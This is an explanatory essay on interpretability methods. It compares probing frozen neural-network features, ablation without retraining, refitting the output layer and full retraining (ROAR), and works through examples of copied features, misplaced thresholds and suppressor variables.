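# Probing frozen features without retraining the classifier: what it shows about information a network already encodes

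## What is kept fixed when frozen features are probed?

Probing tests what information a trained neural network holds in its internal activations. A researcher runs inputs through the network, records the activations, and tests whether a classifier can predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or whether a word is a noun. In one common variant, the researcher also removes some of the activations and, without retraining the classifier, measures how far its accuracy falls. People who use this variant often say that it measures what the network has already learned, whereas retraining would measure what a classifier could still learn from the remaining activations. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which parts of the system stay fixed during the test, which the word "classifier" doesn't make fully clear.

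### Encoder, output layer and probe

A classification network has two parts. An encoder uses a series of layers to turn the input into a list of numbers, and a last layer turns that list into a prediction. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, write the network as h(E(x)), where E maps the input x to a representation and h maps the representation to a label. The numbers are called features, or activations, and each comes from one unit of the network. The last layer, or output layer, is usually simple. It computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products and a constant, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Training adjusts both parts together, so the encoder produces features that suit this particular output layer.

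Features are frozen when the weights that produce them no longer change. The same photograph then always yields the same features, so a researcher can compute them once, store them, and fit any number of classifiers to them.

The linear probe, the standard tool for this, goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). At each layer, they took the features h and fitted softmax(Wh + b), the same form as an output layer, with weights W and constants b that belonged only to the probe. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so fitting the probes did not change it, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the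 general idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in language systems.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99 per cent of validation images wrong. The error was 94 per cent after the network's first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between. In a smaller experiment, they probed a network for recognising handwritten digits while its layers still had their random starting weights, and probe error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across those layers. A good probe score therefore does not prove that training put the information there.

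"The classifier" can mean either the network's output layer or the probe. The output layer is trained with the encoder on the network's own task, while the probe is added later and trained to predict something the researcher chooses. In Belinkov's example, the network judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the probe labels parts of speech. The probe's score then depends on the probe, the network, and the datasets used to train each. The two classifiers are easiest to confuse in cases like ResNet-50, where both are linear and predict the same 1,000 classes. But the network's predictions use only the output layer, so holding that layer fixed preserves part of the original network, whereas holding the probe fixed preserves only the researcher's addition.

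### Four procedures

Ablation means replacing some of a network's activations with a value that does not depend on the input. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) clamped the activity of individual units to zero, or of whole feature maps (all the outputs of one filter) in image networks, and measured accuracy as it silenced more of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) set one unit's weight and bias to zero at a time and passed held-out images through the network. It measured the drop in accuracy both overall and for each class, since a unit may matter a great deal for one class and hardly at all for the rest. Neither paper trained anything after the ablation.

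Information need not line up with single units, so researchers also ablate directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the formula for a feature vector h and a direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The fraction measures how far h extends along w, and the subtraction removes that component while leaving everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The direction w often comes from a probe. Iterative Nullspace Projection fits a linear probe for some property, removes the probe's direction, and repeats both steps on what is left. Each new probe tests what survived the previous removal, so the classifier does change between rounds.

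Some authors use "ablation" for a more drastic procedure. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a text from gamma-ray astronomy, defines it as retraining the model without one of its input features and comparing performance before and after. A reader told only that an ablation lowered accuracy by five points cannot tell which procedure was used.

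Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) retrained networks on the largest scale, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a chosen share of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained five new networks for each condition on the altered images, starting from random weights. The features they removed were parts of the input, and the final score did not depend on any component of the original network.

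| Procedure | Change to the features | What the researcher trains afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the intact features | None | A probe, on top of the frozen encoder | Alain and Bengio |
| Fixed-classifier test | Ablation | Nothing; the score comes from the output layer or from a probe fitted before the ablation | *On the importance of single directions for generalization* |
| Refitted-classifier test | Ablation | A new classifier on the ablated features; the encoder stays frozen | The repeated probes of Iterative Nullspace Projection |
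| Full retraining | Removal from the training and test data | The whole network, from random starting weights | Hooker and colleagues |

The effect of ablating a unit can depend heavily on what is kept fixed. Suppose two units carry identical copies of a signal that determines the label, and the output layer puts all its weight on the first copy. A probe on the intact features scores 100 per cent. If the first unit is ablated and the output layer is kept, accuracy drops to chance. If the output layer is refitted after the same ablation, it moves its weight to the second copy and accuracy returns to 100 per cent. Full retraining might give either result, since a new encoder may learn quite different features from whatever the researcher left in the data. Researchers disagree over which result deserves more trust, partly because ablated features may be unlike anything in the old classifier's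 training data.

### What "encoded" can mean

All four procedures produce an accuracy, which people interpret as showing that the features "encode" a property. Belinkov found that researchers write about the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms.

The obvious candidate for a definition is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label with even odds has an entropy of one bit. If the features bring a perfect reasoner to 90 per cent confidence on every input, and that confidence is justified, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the features carry the other 0.53 bits. In symbols, for a property T and a representation R,

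I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(T | R) the uncertainty that is left once R is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that estimating this quantity is the natural way to make sense of probing.

Taken literally, though, the definition leads somewhere odd. A theorem called the data processing inequality holds that computation cannot add information. A network computes its features from the input and from nothing else, so the features can never hold more information about the label than the input did:

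I(label; features) ≤ I(label; input)

Mutual information with the label cannot increase from one layer of ResNet-50 to the next, yet probe error falls from 99 per cent to 31 per cent through the network. Alain and Bengio illustrated this puzzle by printing a photograph of a lion beside the raw code of an image file. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would let a person on the savannah recognise the danger in time.

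For language networks, the inequality can become an equality. Pimentel and colleagues considered BERT, a widely used network that turns each word of a sentence into a feature vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so we know without training a probe that they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

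Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final internal state in a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. The proof assumes random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. With access to the states at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered prompts of 20 word pieces from the small GPT-2 model without error. If a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. The theorem requires smooth activation functions and discrete inputs such as text. Image networks, by contrast, can and do discard detail. The theorem also allows the differences between states to be very small. In the first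 layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in the sample were about 0.001 apart, and it is far from obvious that later layers could make much use of so small a gap.

Mutual information is a poor guide to what a network has learned, because it is just as high after a layer that does no useful work as before it, provided the layer destroys no information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the most powerful probe available, since a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the true value. They add that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the representation. Their measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. In theory, BERT's features contain everything that a simple embedding of the isolated word contains, and more. But for part-of-speech labels, the estimate for BERT was lower than the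 estimate for the simple embedding in six of eleven languages, which the data processing inequality rules out for the true values. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. A trained probe therefore measures how much information a classifier of that type extracted with that much training.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this limitation into a definition. Choose a set V of permitted classifiers, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest penalty without access to X. The usable information is the difference:

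I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a narrower V the two can differ, which Xu and colleagues explain using intercepted messages. An encrypted message may completely determine the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it creates usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data in general. The output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short program, but without the seed, no observer with realistic computing power can tell it from noise.

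A two-unit example shows how this can happen inside a network. Suppose each unit outputs +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when they agree. The pair determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of the units, and neither unit alone helps predict the label. Under the logarithmic penalty, it does best by answering 50 per cent every time, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two units, the product is +1 exactly when they agree. A linear classifier can then read the label from the product, and the usable information rises to one bit. The falling probe errors in ResNet-50 reflect this kind of change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general form of the state before the multiplication,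 in which total information is high but usable information is low because the encoding is strongly nonlinear.

"Encoded" has to mean that a stated kind of classifier can read the information from the features. The choice of classifier can matter even in easy cases. Zhou and Srikumar tested five language representations on part-of-speech labels. A linear classifier fit the training data perfectly for four of them but reached 99.97 per cent for RoBERTa-large, so the best classifier for that one is presumably not linear. On another task, classifying the senses of prepositions, repeated training runs of the same classifier differed in accuracy by as much as 8 per cent. This definition also leaves open whether the network itself uses the information.

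The procedures in the table differ in the set of classifiers they search. Full retraining searches the broadest set, which is every classifier the whole network can represent. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) can therefore treat the resulting accuracy as a rough stand-in for the mutual information between the altered input and the label. Refitting a linear classifier on frozen features searches only linear classifiers. A fixed-classifier test involves no search and scores a single classifier whose weights were set before the ablation. On the same ablated features, that classifier's average penalty can never be lower than that of the best classifier in its family.

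## What does a drop in accuracy measure if the classifier is not refitted?

A fixed-classifier test compares two accuracies: A, on the intact features, and F, from the same classifier after a researcher has ablated some of them. To see what the drop A − F contains, we need a third accuracy, R, which belongs to the best classifier of the same kind on the ablated features. Subtracting R and adding it back gives

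A − F = (A − R) + (R − F)

The two bracketed differences have different causes. Intact accuracy minus refitted accuracy is the loss that no classifier of this form can avoid, so it measures the usable information that disappeared with the ablated features. When this comparison is applied to a model's inputs, statisticians call it "leave one covariate out" (*Semi-knockoffs*, 2026). Refitted minus fixed is a loss that another classifier of the same form would have avoided. The remaining features still contain the information, but the old classifier has the wrong weights or threshold for them.

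In theory, neither bracket can be negative if the original classifier was the most accurate linear classifier for the intact features. The old classifier is one of the candidates in the refit, so R is at least F. Any linear rule on the ablated features is also a linear rule on the intact ones, so A is at least R. Real measurements can violate both inequalities, because researchers fit classifiers to limited data and usually minimise logarithmic loss instead of the number of errors. If R is clearly above A, the original classifier was not the most accurate one possible, and the fair comparison is with a classifier refitted on the intact features.

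For a linear classifier we can also write down exactly what the ablation does. With two classes, the classifier computes a score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b and answers "yes" when the score is positive. If a researcher replaces feature hⱼ, whose average is mⱼ, with a constant c, the score becomes

s′ = s − wⱼ(hⱼ − mⱼ) + wⱼ(c − mⱼ)

The first subtraction removes the part of the feature's contribution that varies between inputs. The last term is the same for every input, so it has the same effect as changing the threshold, and it is zero if c is the feature's average. The choice of constant therefore doesn't affect the order in which the classifier ranks the inputs. In a network with 1,000 classes, each class's score shifts by its own amount.

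The three examples that follow use two equally likely classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

### A copied feature

Adding noise to the earlier example of two identical units makes it more realistic. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let h₁ = y + ε, where ε is normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let h₂ be an exact copy of h₁. The classifier predicts y from the sign of h₁ and gives h₂ no weight. It is wrong only when the noise has the opposite sign to y and a size greater than 1, so its accuracy is 84.1 per cent.

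Setting h₂ to zero changes nothing, but setting h₁ to zero gives every input a score of zero, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent. As before, refitting restores accuracy, here to 84.1 per cent. The drop of 34.1 points is 0 + 34.1 in the identity, so all of it comes from this classifier's reliance on h₁.

That reliance depends partly on which weights training happened to produce. The weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (2, −1) all give the same score on intact features, so they can't be distinguished by their accuracy on intact data. With h₁ set to zero, the first gives 50 per cent accuracy. The second still gives 84.1 per cent, because halving a score doesn't change its sign. The third gives 15.9 per cent, because its prediction is now the sign of −h₂. An accuracy that far below chance is good evidence that the information survived, because reversing the answers would bring accuracy back to 84.1 per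 cent. Training that penalises large squared weights would produce (½, ½). Ablating either copy alone would then leave accuracy at 84.1 per cent, and ablating both would reduce it to 50 per cent.

Something similar can happen with models fitted to data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a test that shuffled one input at a time without refitting the model. The test missed a relevant input, presumably because the model relied mainly on another input.

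Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examined a closely related choice for Shapley values, a scoring rule from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a model's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The "interventional" version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the "observational" version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. The difference showed up in a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with features the model did use.

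Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. The interventional version suits a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. When they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values in a model of loan defaults, the predicted risk fell much further if they had used the interventional version to rank the features. For biological discovery, they favor the observational version, which recovered more of the true genes in a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree. Some recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while others object that it tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

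A fixed-classifier test is true to the model in this sense. Refitting makes the result depend on the data as well. The observational version would split the credit between two copies, but a refitted-classifier test credits neither, because the refitted classifier can use either copy when the other is removed. A probe trained on either copy alone would score 84.1 per cent. So it is correct both that h₂ is worthless by the two ablation tests and that it is as good as h₁ by a test of presence.

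### A misplaced threshold

Now let h₁ and h₂ be two measurements, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Both average 2 in the "yes" class and 0 in the "no" class. The best rule answers "yes" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 2, and it is right 92.1 per cent of the time.

With h₂ set to zero, the unchanged rule gives "yes" only when h₁ exceeds 2. Half of the "yes" cases fail that test, while 97.7 per cent of the "no" cases are still classified correctly, so accuracy is 73.9 per cent. If the researcher instead sets h₂ to its overall average of 1, the rule becomes h₁ > 1 and accuracy is 84.1 per cent. Refitting the classifier produces the same rule. Of the total drop of about 18 percentage points, 8 come from losing a useful measurement and 10 from choosing zero as the replacement. In real networks, replacing with the average does not always reduce accuracy less. *On the importance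 of single directions for generalization* found that ablating to zero reduced it less.

The threshold deserves its own measurement. Let T be the accuracy after the researcher moves only the threshold and leaves the weights alone. Then

A − F = (A − R) + (R − T) + (T − F)

where the middle bracket is due to unsuitable weights and the last to the threshold. In the present example the middle bracket is zero. In the copied pair it is the entire drop, since no threshold can help when every input gets the same score.

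AUROC is a simpler check. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. In this example, replacing h₂ with any constant lowers AUROC from 0.977 to 0.921.

The threshold term can be very large. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a linear probe on the frozen features of a video question-answering model to predict whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed for an answer. They then applied the probe unchanged to a different benchmark. They ablated nothing, but the arithmetic is the same because a fixed classifier was applied to features with a new distribution. The probe classified 99.3 per cent of the new cases as having enough evidence, although only 13.1 per cent did, and its accuracy was 13.8 per cent. A threshold chosen on the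 new data raised accuracy to 86.8 per cent. The unchanged probe had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for one trained on the new benchmark, so it kept most of its ability to rank the cases.

The 86.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always answered "not ready" would have scored 86.9 per cent on these data. When one class is rare, accuracy may barely reflect what a probe has retained, which is a good reason to report AUROC as well or to balance the classes. Choosing a new threshold from only a few labels can also lower accuracy. Ben-Ami and colleagues found this with a threshold based on eight labelled videos, on five balanced test sets where the old threshold was already within a point of the best one.

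*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used balanced classes, with one correct and one wrong version of each medical fact. At a fixed threshold, the probes' accuracy was 64 to 74 per cent on textbook language and 54 to 68 per cent on other styles, such as clinical notes and patients' own wording. A threshold tuned on one style also did not transfer to another, even where the AUROC did.

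*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) gives a condition under which a new threshold is enough for a detector of fake images. If the change in the data shifts the detector's error in log-odds by the same amount for every image, adding one number to all its scores corrects its decisions. Our example meets the condition exactly, because setting h₂ to zero leaves every score too low by the same amount.

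*Watching the wrong thing*, an audit of two systems for detecting synthetic speech, distinguishes between possible faults by trying repairs from smallest to largest. Each system ends in a linear layer that takes in 160 features. Moving the threshold changes one number, and refitting the last layer changes 161. If neither helps, the paper attributes the fault to the features, and repairing the smaller system then means retraining about 297,000 parameters. On recordings from an unfamiliar collection, this smaller system wrongly rejected 702 genuine clips and wrongly accepted 64 fakes. Such one-sided errors, like the missed "yes" cases in our example, suggest a misplaced threshold. Unsuitable weights can also cause them, so only trying the repairs can show which is at fault.

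### A feature that cancels noise

In the third example, the obvious interpretation is wrong even though fixed and refitted accuracy are equal. Let y again be +1 or −1, and let n be normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The features are h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n. The classifier outputs the sign of h₁ − h₂, which equals y, so it is always correct.

If h₂ is set to zero, which is also its average, the classifier outputs the sign of y + n, and accuracy falls from 100 to 69.1 per cent. Refitting doesn't help, because the sign of h₁ is already the best guess that h₁ permits. The identity therefore splits the drop into 30.9 + 0, so all of it is lost information. But h₂ is pure noise, and a probe trained on it alone would score 50 per cent, so the drop doesn't show that h₂ encoded part of the answer.

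The lost information was in the combination of h₁ and h₂. If h₁ is 3, then either y is +1 and the noise is 2, or y is −1 and the noise is 4, and h₂ determines which. The mutual information with the label is zero bits for h₂ alone, about 0.16 bits for h₁ alone, and the full one bit for the pair. A − R measures what a feature adds to the others, which can be far more or far less than what it holds by itself. The copied feature, by contrast with h₂, held plenty of information about the label but added none to the other features.

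Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same construction to warn researchers who decode mental states from brain recordings. In their example, one channel picks up a signal of interest and a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, while a second channel picks up only the disturbance. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving both large weights of equal size. Researchers can infer from these nonzero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might therefore cut in the wrong place.

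Their second example is more extreme. The two classes have different averages only in the first channel, so the second channel has no information of its own about the class. The optimal classifier still gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The means and covariances in the example imply an accuracy of about 99.0 per cent with both channels and 93.1 per cent without the second, whether the second channel is set to zero or the classifier is refitted without it.

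Statisticians call such features suppressor variables, because a model can use them to suppress noise. *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites literature for the term going back to 1941. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, even though age alone would not help predict the disease. Lighting can play the same role in images. *cc-Shapley* explains the effect causally. The label and the noise both cause h₁, and two unrelated causes become informative about each other once we know the value of their common effect.

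For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues propose using each feature's covariance with the classifier's score instead of its weight. This covariance shows how strongly the feature varies with what the classifier extracts. They call the list of these covariances an activation pattern. In the noise-cancelling example, the weights are 1 and −1, but the pattern is 1 and 0, which excludes h₂. In the copied pair, the weights are 1 and 0, but both features have the same covariance with the score, so the pattern shows that both carry the signal although the classifier uses only one.

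They tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true layout. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers had large weights in one corner of the grid where there was no signal, consistently enough that a significance test would have found them significant. However, the quality of a pattern depends on the quality of the classifier it comes from, and any noise left in the score will also appear in the pattern.

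*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a suppressor should not count as important, because an important feature must be statistically dependent on the target. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for importance tests, instead holds that measures based on a model's loss quantify the model's reliance on a feature under a particular intervention, not the feature's statistical dependence on the target. The second position fits ablation better. The classifier needs h₂, so a researcher who wants to know what keeps the network accurate should count it. It is an error, though, to use the same drop in accuracy to locate where the network encodes y.

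### When the later layers are not linear

The formula for s′ applies to ablations in the last set of features before a linear output layer. The effect of an ablation in an earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers before reaching the output, so reliance and threshold no longer account for the whole gap between fixed and refitted accuracy.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) compares how shuffling one input at a time affects linear models and more flexible ones. It proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling an input raises the squared error, on average, by an amount that depends only on the input's weight and spread, regardless of its correlations with other inputs. Hooker and Mentch also fitted random forests and small neural networks to data simulated from a known linear formula with ten inputs. When the inputs were independent, these models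 ranked them in the same order as the linear model. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the flexible models ranked both above three others with identical true effects, and often above one with a larger effect.

Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. If two inputs almost always rise and fall together, shuffling one creates combinations absent from the training data, and the model's predictions there depend on the quirks of the learning method. In a second simulation, only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. A random forest's predictions depended only on that input in the region where it had data, but outside that region they began to depend on the irrelevant input too. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) finds the same weakness in every non-trivial importance measure based on permutation. Replacing values with a constant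 can also create unfamiliar combinations, so in a deep network part of R − F may reflect behaviour that never occurs on real inputs.

### Inferences from fixed and refitted accuracy

*Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) notes that fixed-model and refitted measures may give similar results when features are independent. But similar results don't imply that the features are independent. In the noise-cancelling example, the two accuracies are identical even though the features have a correlation of 0.89.

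The table assumes that the two classes are equally likely and that the refit used the same kind of classifier and enough data. "No drop" means a difference within sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs and an accuracy near 84 per cent, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points.

| Fixed accuracy | Refitted accuracy | What one may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | No drop | This kind of classifier can do without the ablated feature as long as it has the others | Whether the feature carries the property, as a copy does, and whether the classifier gives it any weight |
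| Drop | No drop | The remaining features hold everything this kind of classifier needs; the old classifier does not suit them | Whether the weights or the threshold are to blame, which moving the threshold alone can show; in deeper layers, also extrapolation |
| Drop | Smaller drop | The ablation removed some usable information, and the fixed test overstates how much | How the excess divides between weights, threshold and extrapolation |
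| Drop | Equal drop | The whole drop is lost usable information, and the old classifier is still as good as any of its kind | Whether the feature predicts the property by itself or is a suppressor |
| Below chance | Above chance | The remaining features carry the property, but the old classifier now tends to give the opposite answer | Whether the ablated feature carried the property as well |
| At chance | At chance | No classifier of this kind can predict the property from what remains | Whether a more flexible classifier could |
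| Any result | Above the intact accuracy | The original classifier was not the best of its kind | How much information the ablation removed, until someone also refits on the intact features |
| Above the refitted accuracy | Below the fixed accuracy | The refit failed to find the best classifier | Everything that depends on R |

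## Should the classifier be retrained after features are removed?

Retraining the classifier after removing features helps researchers tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the old weights don't suit the features that remain. Those who object to retraining say that the new accuracy is evidence about the new classifier, when the aim was to study the old one. The dispute developed in research on attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's prediction. Nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers tested these methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell.

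### The case for retraining

Hooker and colleagues objected that images with missing pixels are unlike anything in the network's training data. Accuracy might fall because the deleted pixels were important or because the network performs poorly on such unfamiliar images, and the size of the drop doesn't show which. Filling the gaps with a neutral colour doesn't solve this problem, since a colour is neutral only if the network has learned to ignore it.

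They named their full-retraining procedure ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. Its steps are:

1. Train a network on intact images, then use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
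4. Do the same with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.
5. Compare the results. A good attribution method should lower accuracy more than the random choice does.

The retrained networks can learn that the average colour carries no information, so a drop in accuracy should no longer be due to the altered images being unfamiliar. Retraining takes a lot of computation, however. To test 18 methods on three collections of photographs, Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets, including some in which they kept the highest-scoring pixels and removed the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

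Their best evidence for retraining comes from replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original ResNet-50 then classified 0.5 per cent of the test images correctly, where guessing would get 0.1 per cent. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent for networks trained on intact images. If we split the 76-point drop as in the previous section, 13 points remain after retraining and the other 63 come from keeping the old network.

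Without retraining, the study's three basic attribution methods all appeared to work, because accuracy fell quickly as pixels were removed. After retraining, all three did worse than random deletion on every dataset and at every level of removal. Two of the three were the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

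Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset for which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label "yes" when z > 0

Here z, η and ε are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so four features carry the signal z, while all 16 carry the disturbance η, which is roughly ten times as strong. A linear model was fitted by least squares, and features were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the informative features were being removed first. With retraining, it stayed level until only the four informative features were left to remove.

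The fixed model failed for a reason less favourable to ROAR than Hooker and colleagues suggest. As the formula shows, a least-squares model has to cancel η, and it uses all 16 features to do so. The 12 uninformative features are therefore suppressor variables, like the noise feature in the previous section. When they are removed, the model no longer cancels η, which swamps the signal. A retrained model can cancel η with the four informative features alone. Judged by the data, the ranking that puts the 12 first is as wrong as it could be, but the original model did depend on them, and the fixed test correctly detected that.

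### From pixels to hidden features

ROAR removes input pixels, and only part of its argument applies to hidden features. If an output layer was trained only on intact activations, zeroing most of them could lower its accuracy either because information was lost or because the input is unlike its training data, and the same ambiguity arises with pixels. The random control is useful here too, because the drop from ablating 50 units that seem important means little until we know the drop from ablating 50 random units.

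Retraining the whole network is harder to apply to hidden features than to input pixels. A pixel has the same position in the image for every network, so a researcher can delete it and train a new network without it. But a hidden unit, say unit 17, is the product of one training run. If training starts again from random weights, unit 17 will usually respond to something else, and the feature under study will no longer exist. The researcher therefore has to freeze everything that produces the feature and retrain only what comes after it.

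*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) silenced filters in the two layers that mattered most for classification, froze the layers before the damaged one, and retrained the network for five passes through the training data. In a further experiment, it silenced a random quarter of a layer's filters at a time and retrained the network after each round until its accuracy stopped improving.

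The ImageNet figures do not transfer to hidden units either, because hidden units may be more or less redundant than pixels. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other closely, which is probably one reason why a random tenth of an image is enough to classify it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

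### What the original network had already learned

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the importance scores, although it has the same architecture. They argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels contained the same information.

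The weakness of retraining is that a new network may learn to use features that the old one ignored. They acknowledge this problem for models trained to select a few inputs and ignore the rest. For these, they recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining, because the new model might otherwise use them and corrupt the result. They do not think the problem arises for deep networks, which have no explicit selection step. But a deep network can also fail to learn from a useful feature, and in that case nobody knows which features to mask.

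The principle behind the objection is Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data. They studied Shapley values and did not retrain models after removing features, but one of their experiments shows how much results can depend on which model a researcher has. In their simulated drug-response data, many genes rise and fall together. They fitted two linear models to the same data, one with a penalty (Lasso) that tends to pick a single gene from such a group and the other with a penalty (Elastic Net) that spreads weight across the group. When they scored both models by the interventional method, the Elastic Net model's scores identified more of the genes that caused the response, a difference that came from how the models were trained.

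Chen and colleagues prefer truth to the model for most applications of explainable AI, but they describe a case where truth to the data helps an auditor. A model that isn't given a sensitive attribute, such as a person's ethnicity, may reconstruct it from correlated inputs, and scores that follow those correlations can reveal this.

The argument for keeping the classifier fixed is that its weights were set before the ablation, so any accuracy that remains must come from something it had already learned. The original ResNet-50 could not classify photographs with nine tenths of their pixels missing. The networks that scored 63.53 per cent learned to do this during retraining, so their score can't be evidence that the original network could.

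I think the argument has to be limited to the accuracy that remains.

A network may score low after the ablation even though its hidden layers still extract useful information from the surviving pixels, because its output layer can no longer use that information. To test for this, a researcher can freeze the hidden layers and refit only the output layer. The features still come from the original training, so the common claim that retraining measures what could be learned applies much less to this test than to full retraining.

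Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), ran experiments that help to show how large the difference is. They removed 90 per cent of the pixels from three collections of images with ten classes each, and then either retrained the whole network from random weights, fine-tuned it (continued training from the existing weights), or fine-tuned only the output layer. An extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the accuracies for pixels removed at random:

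| Training after the removal | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | STL-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal, original network | 99.0% | 94.4% | 80.9% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Whole network, fine-tuned | 56.0% | 42.2% | 33.9% |
| Output layer only, fine-tuned | 32.9% | 19.1% | 15.3% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. Part of the gap between the rows comes from different amounts of training, because fine-tuning used 20 per cent of the training images, or 10 per cent when it changed only the output layer. Even so, most of the accuracy that full retraining recovers seems to depend on learning new features.

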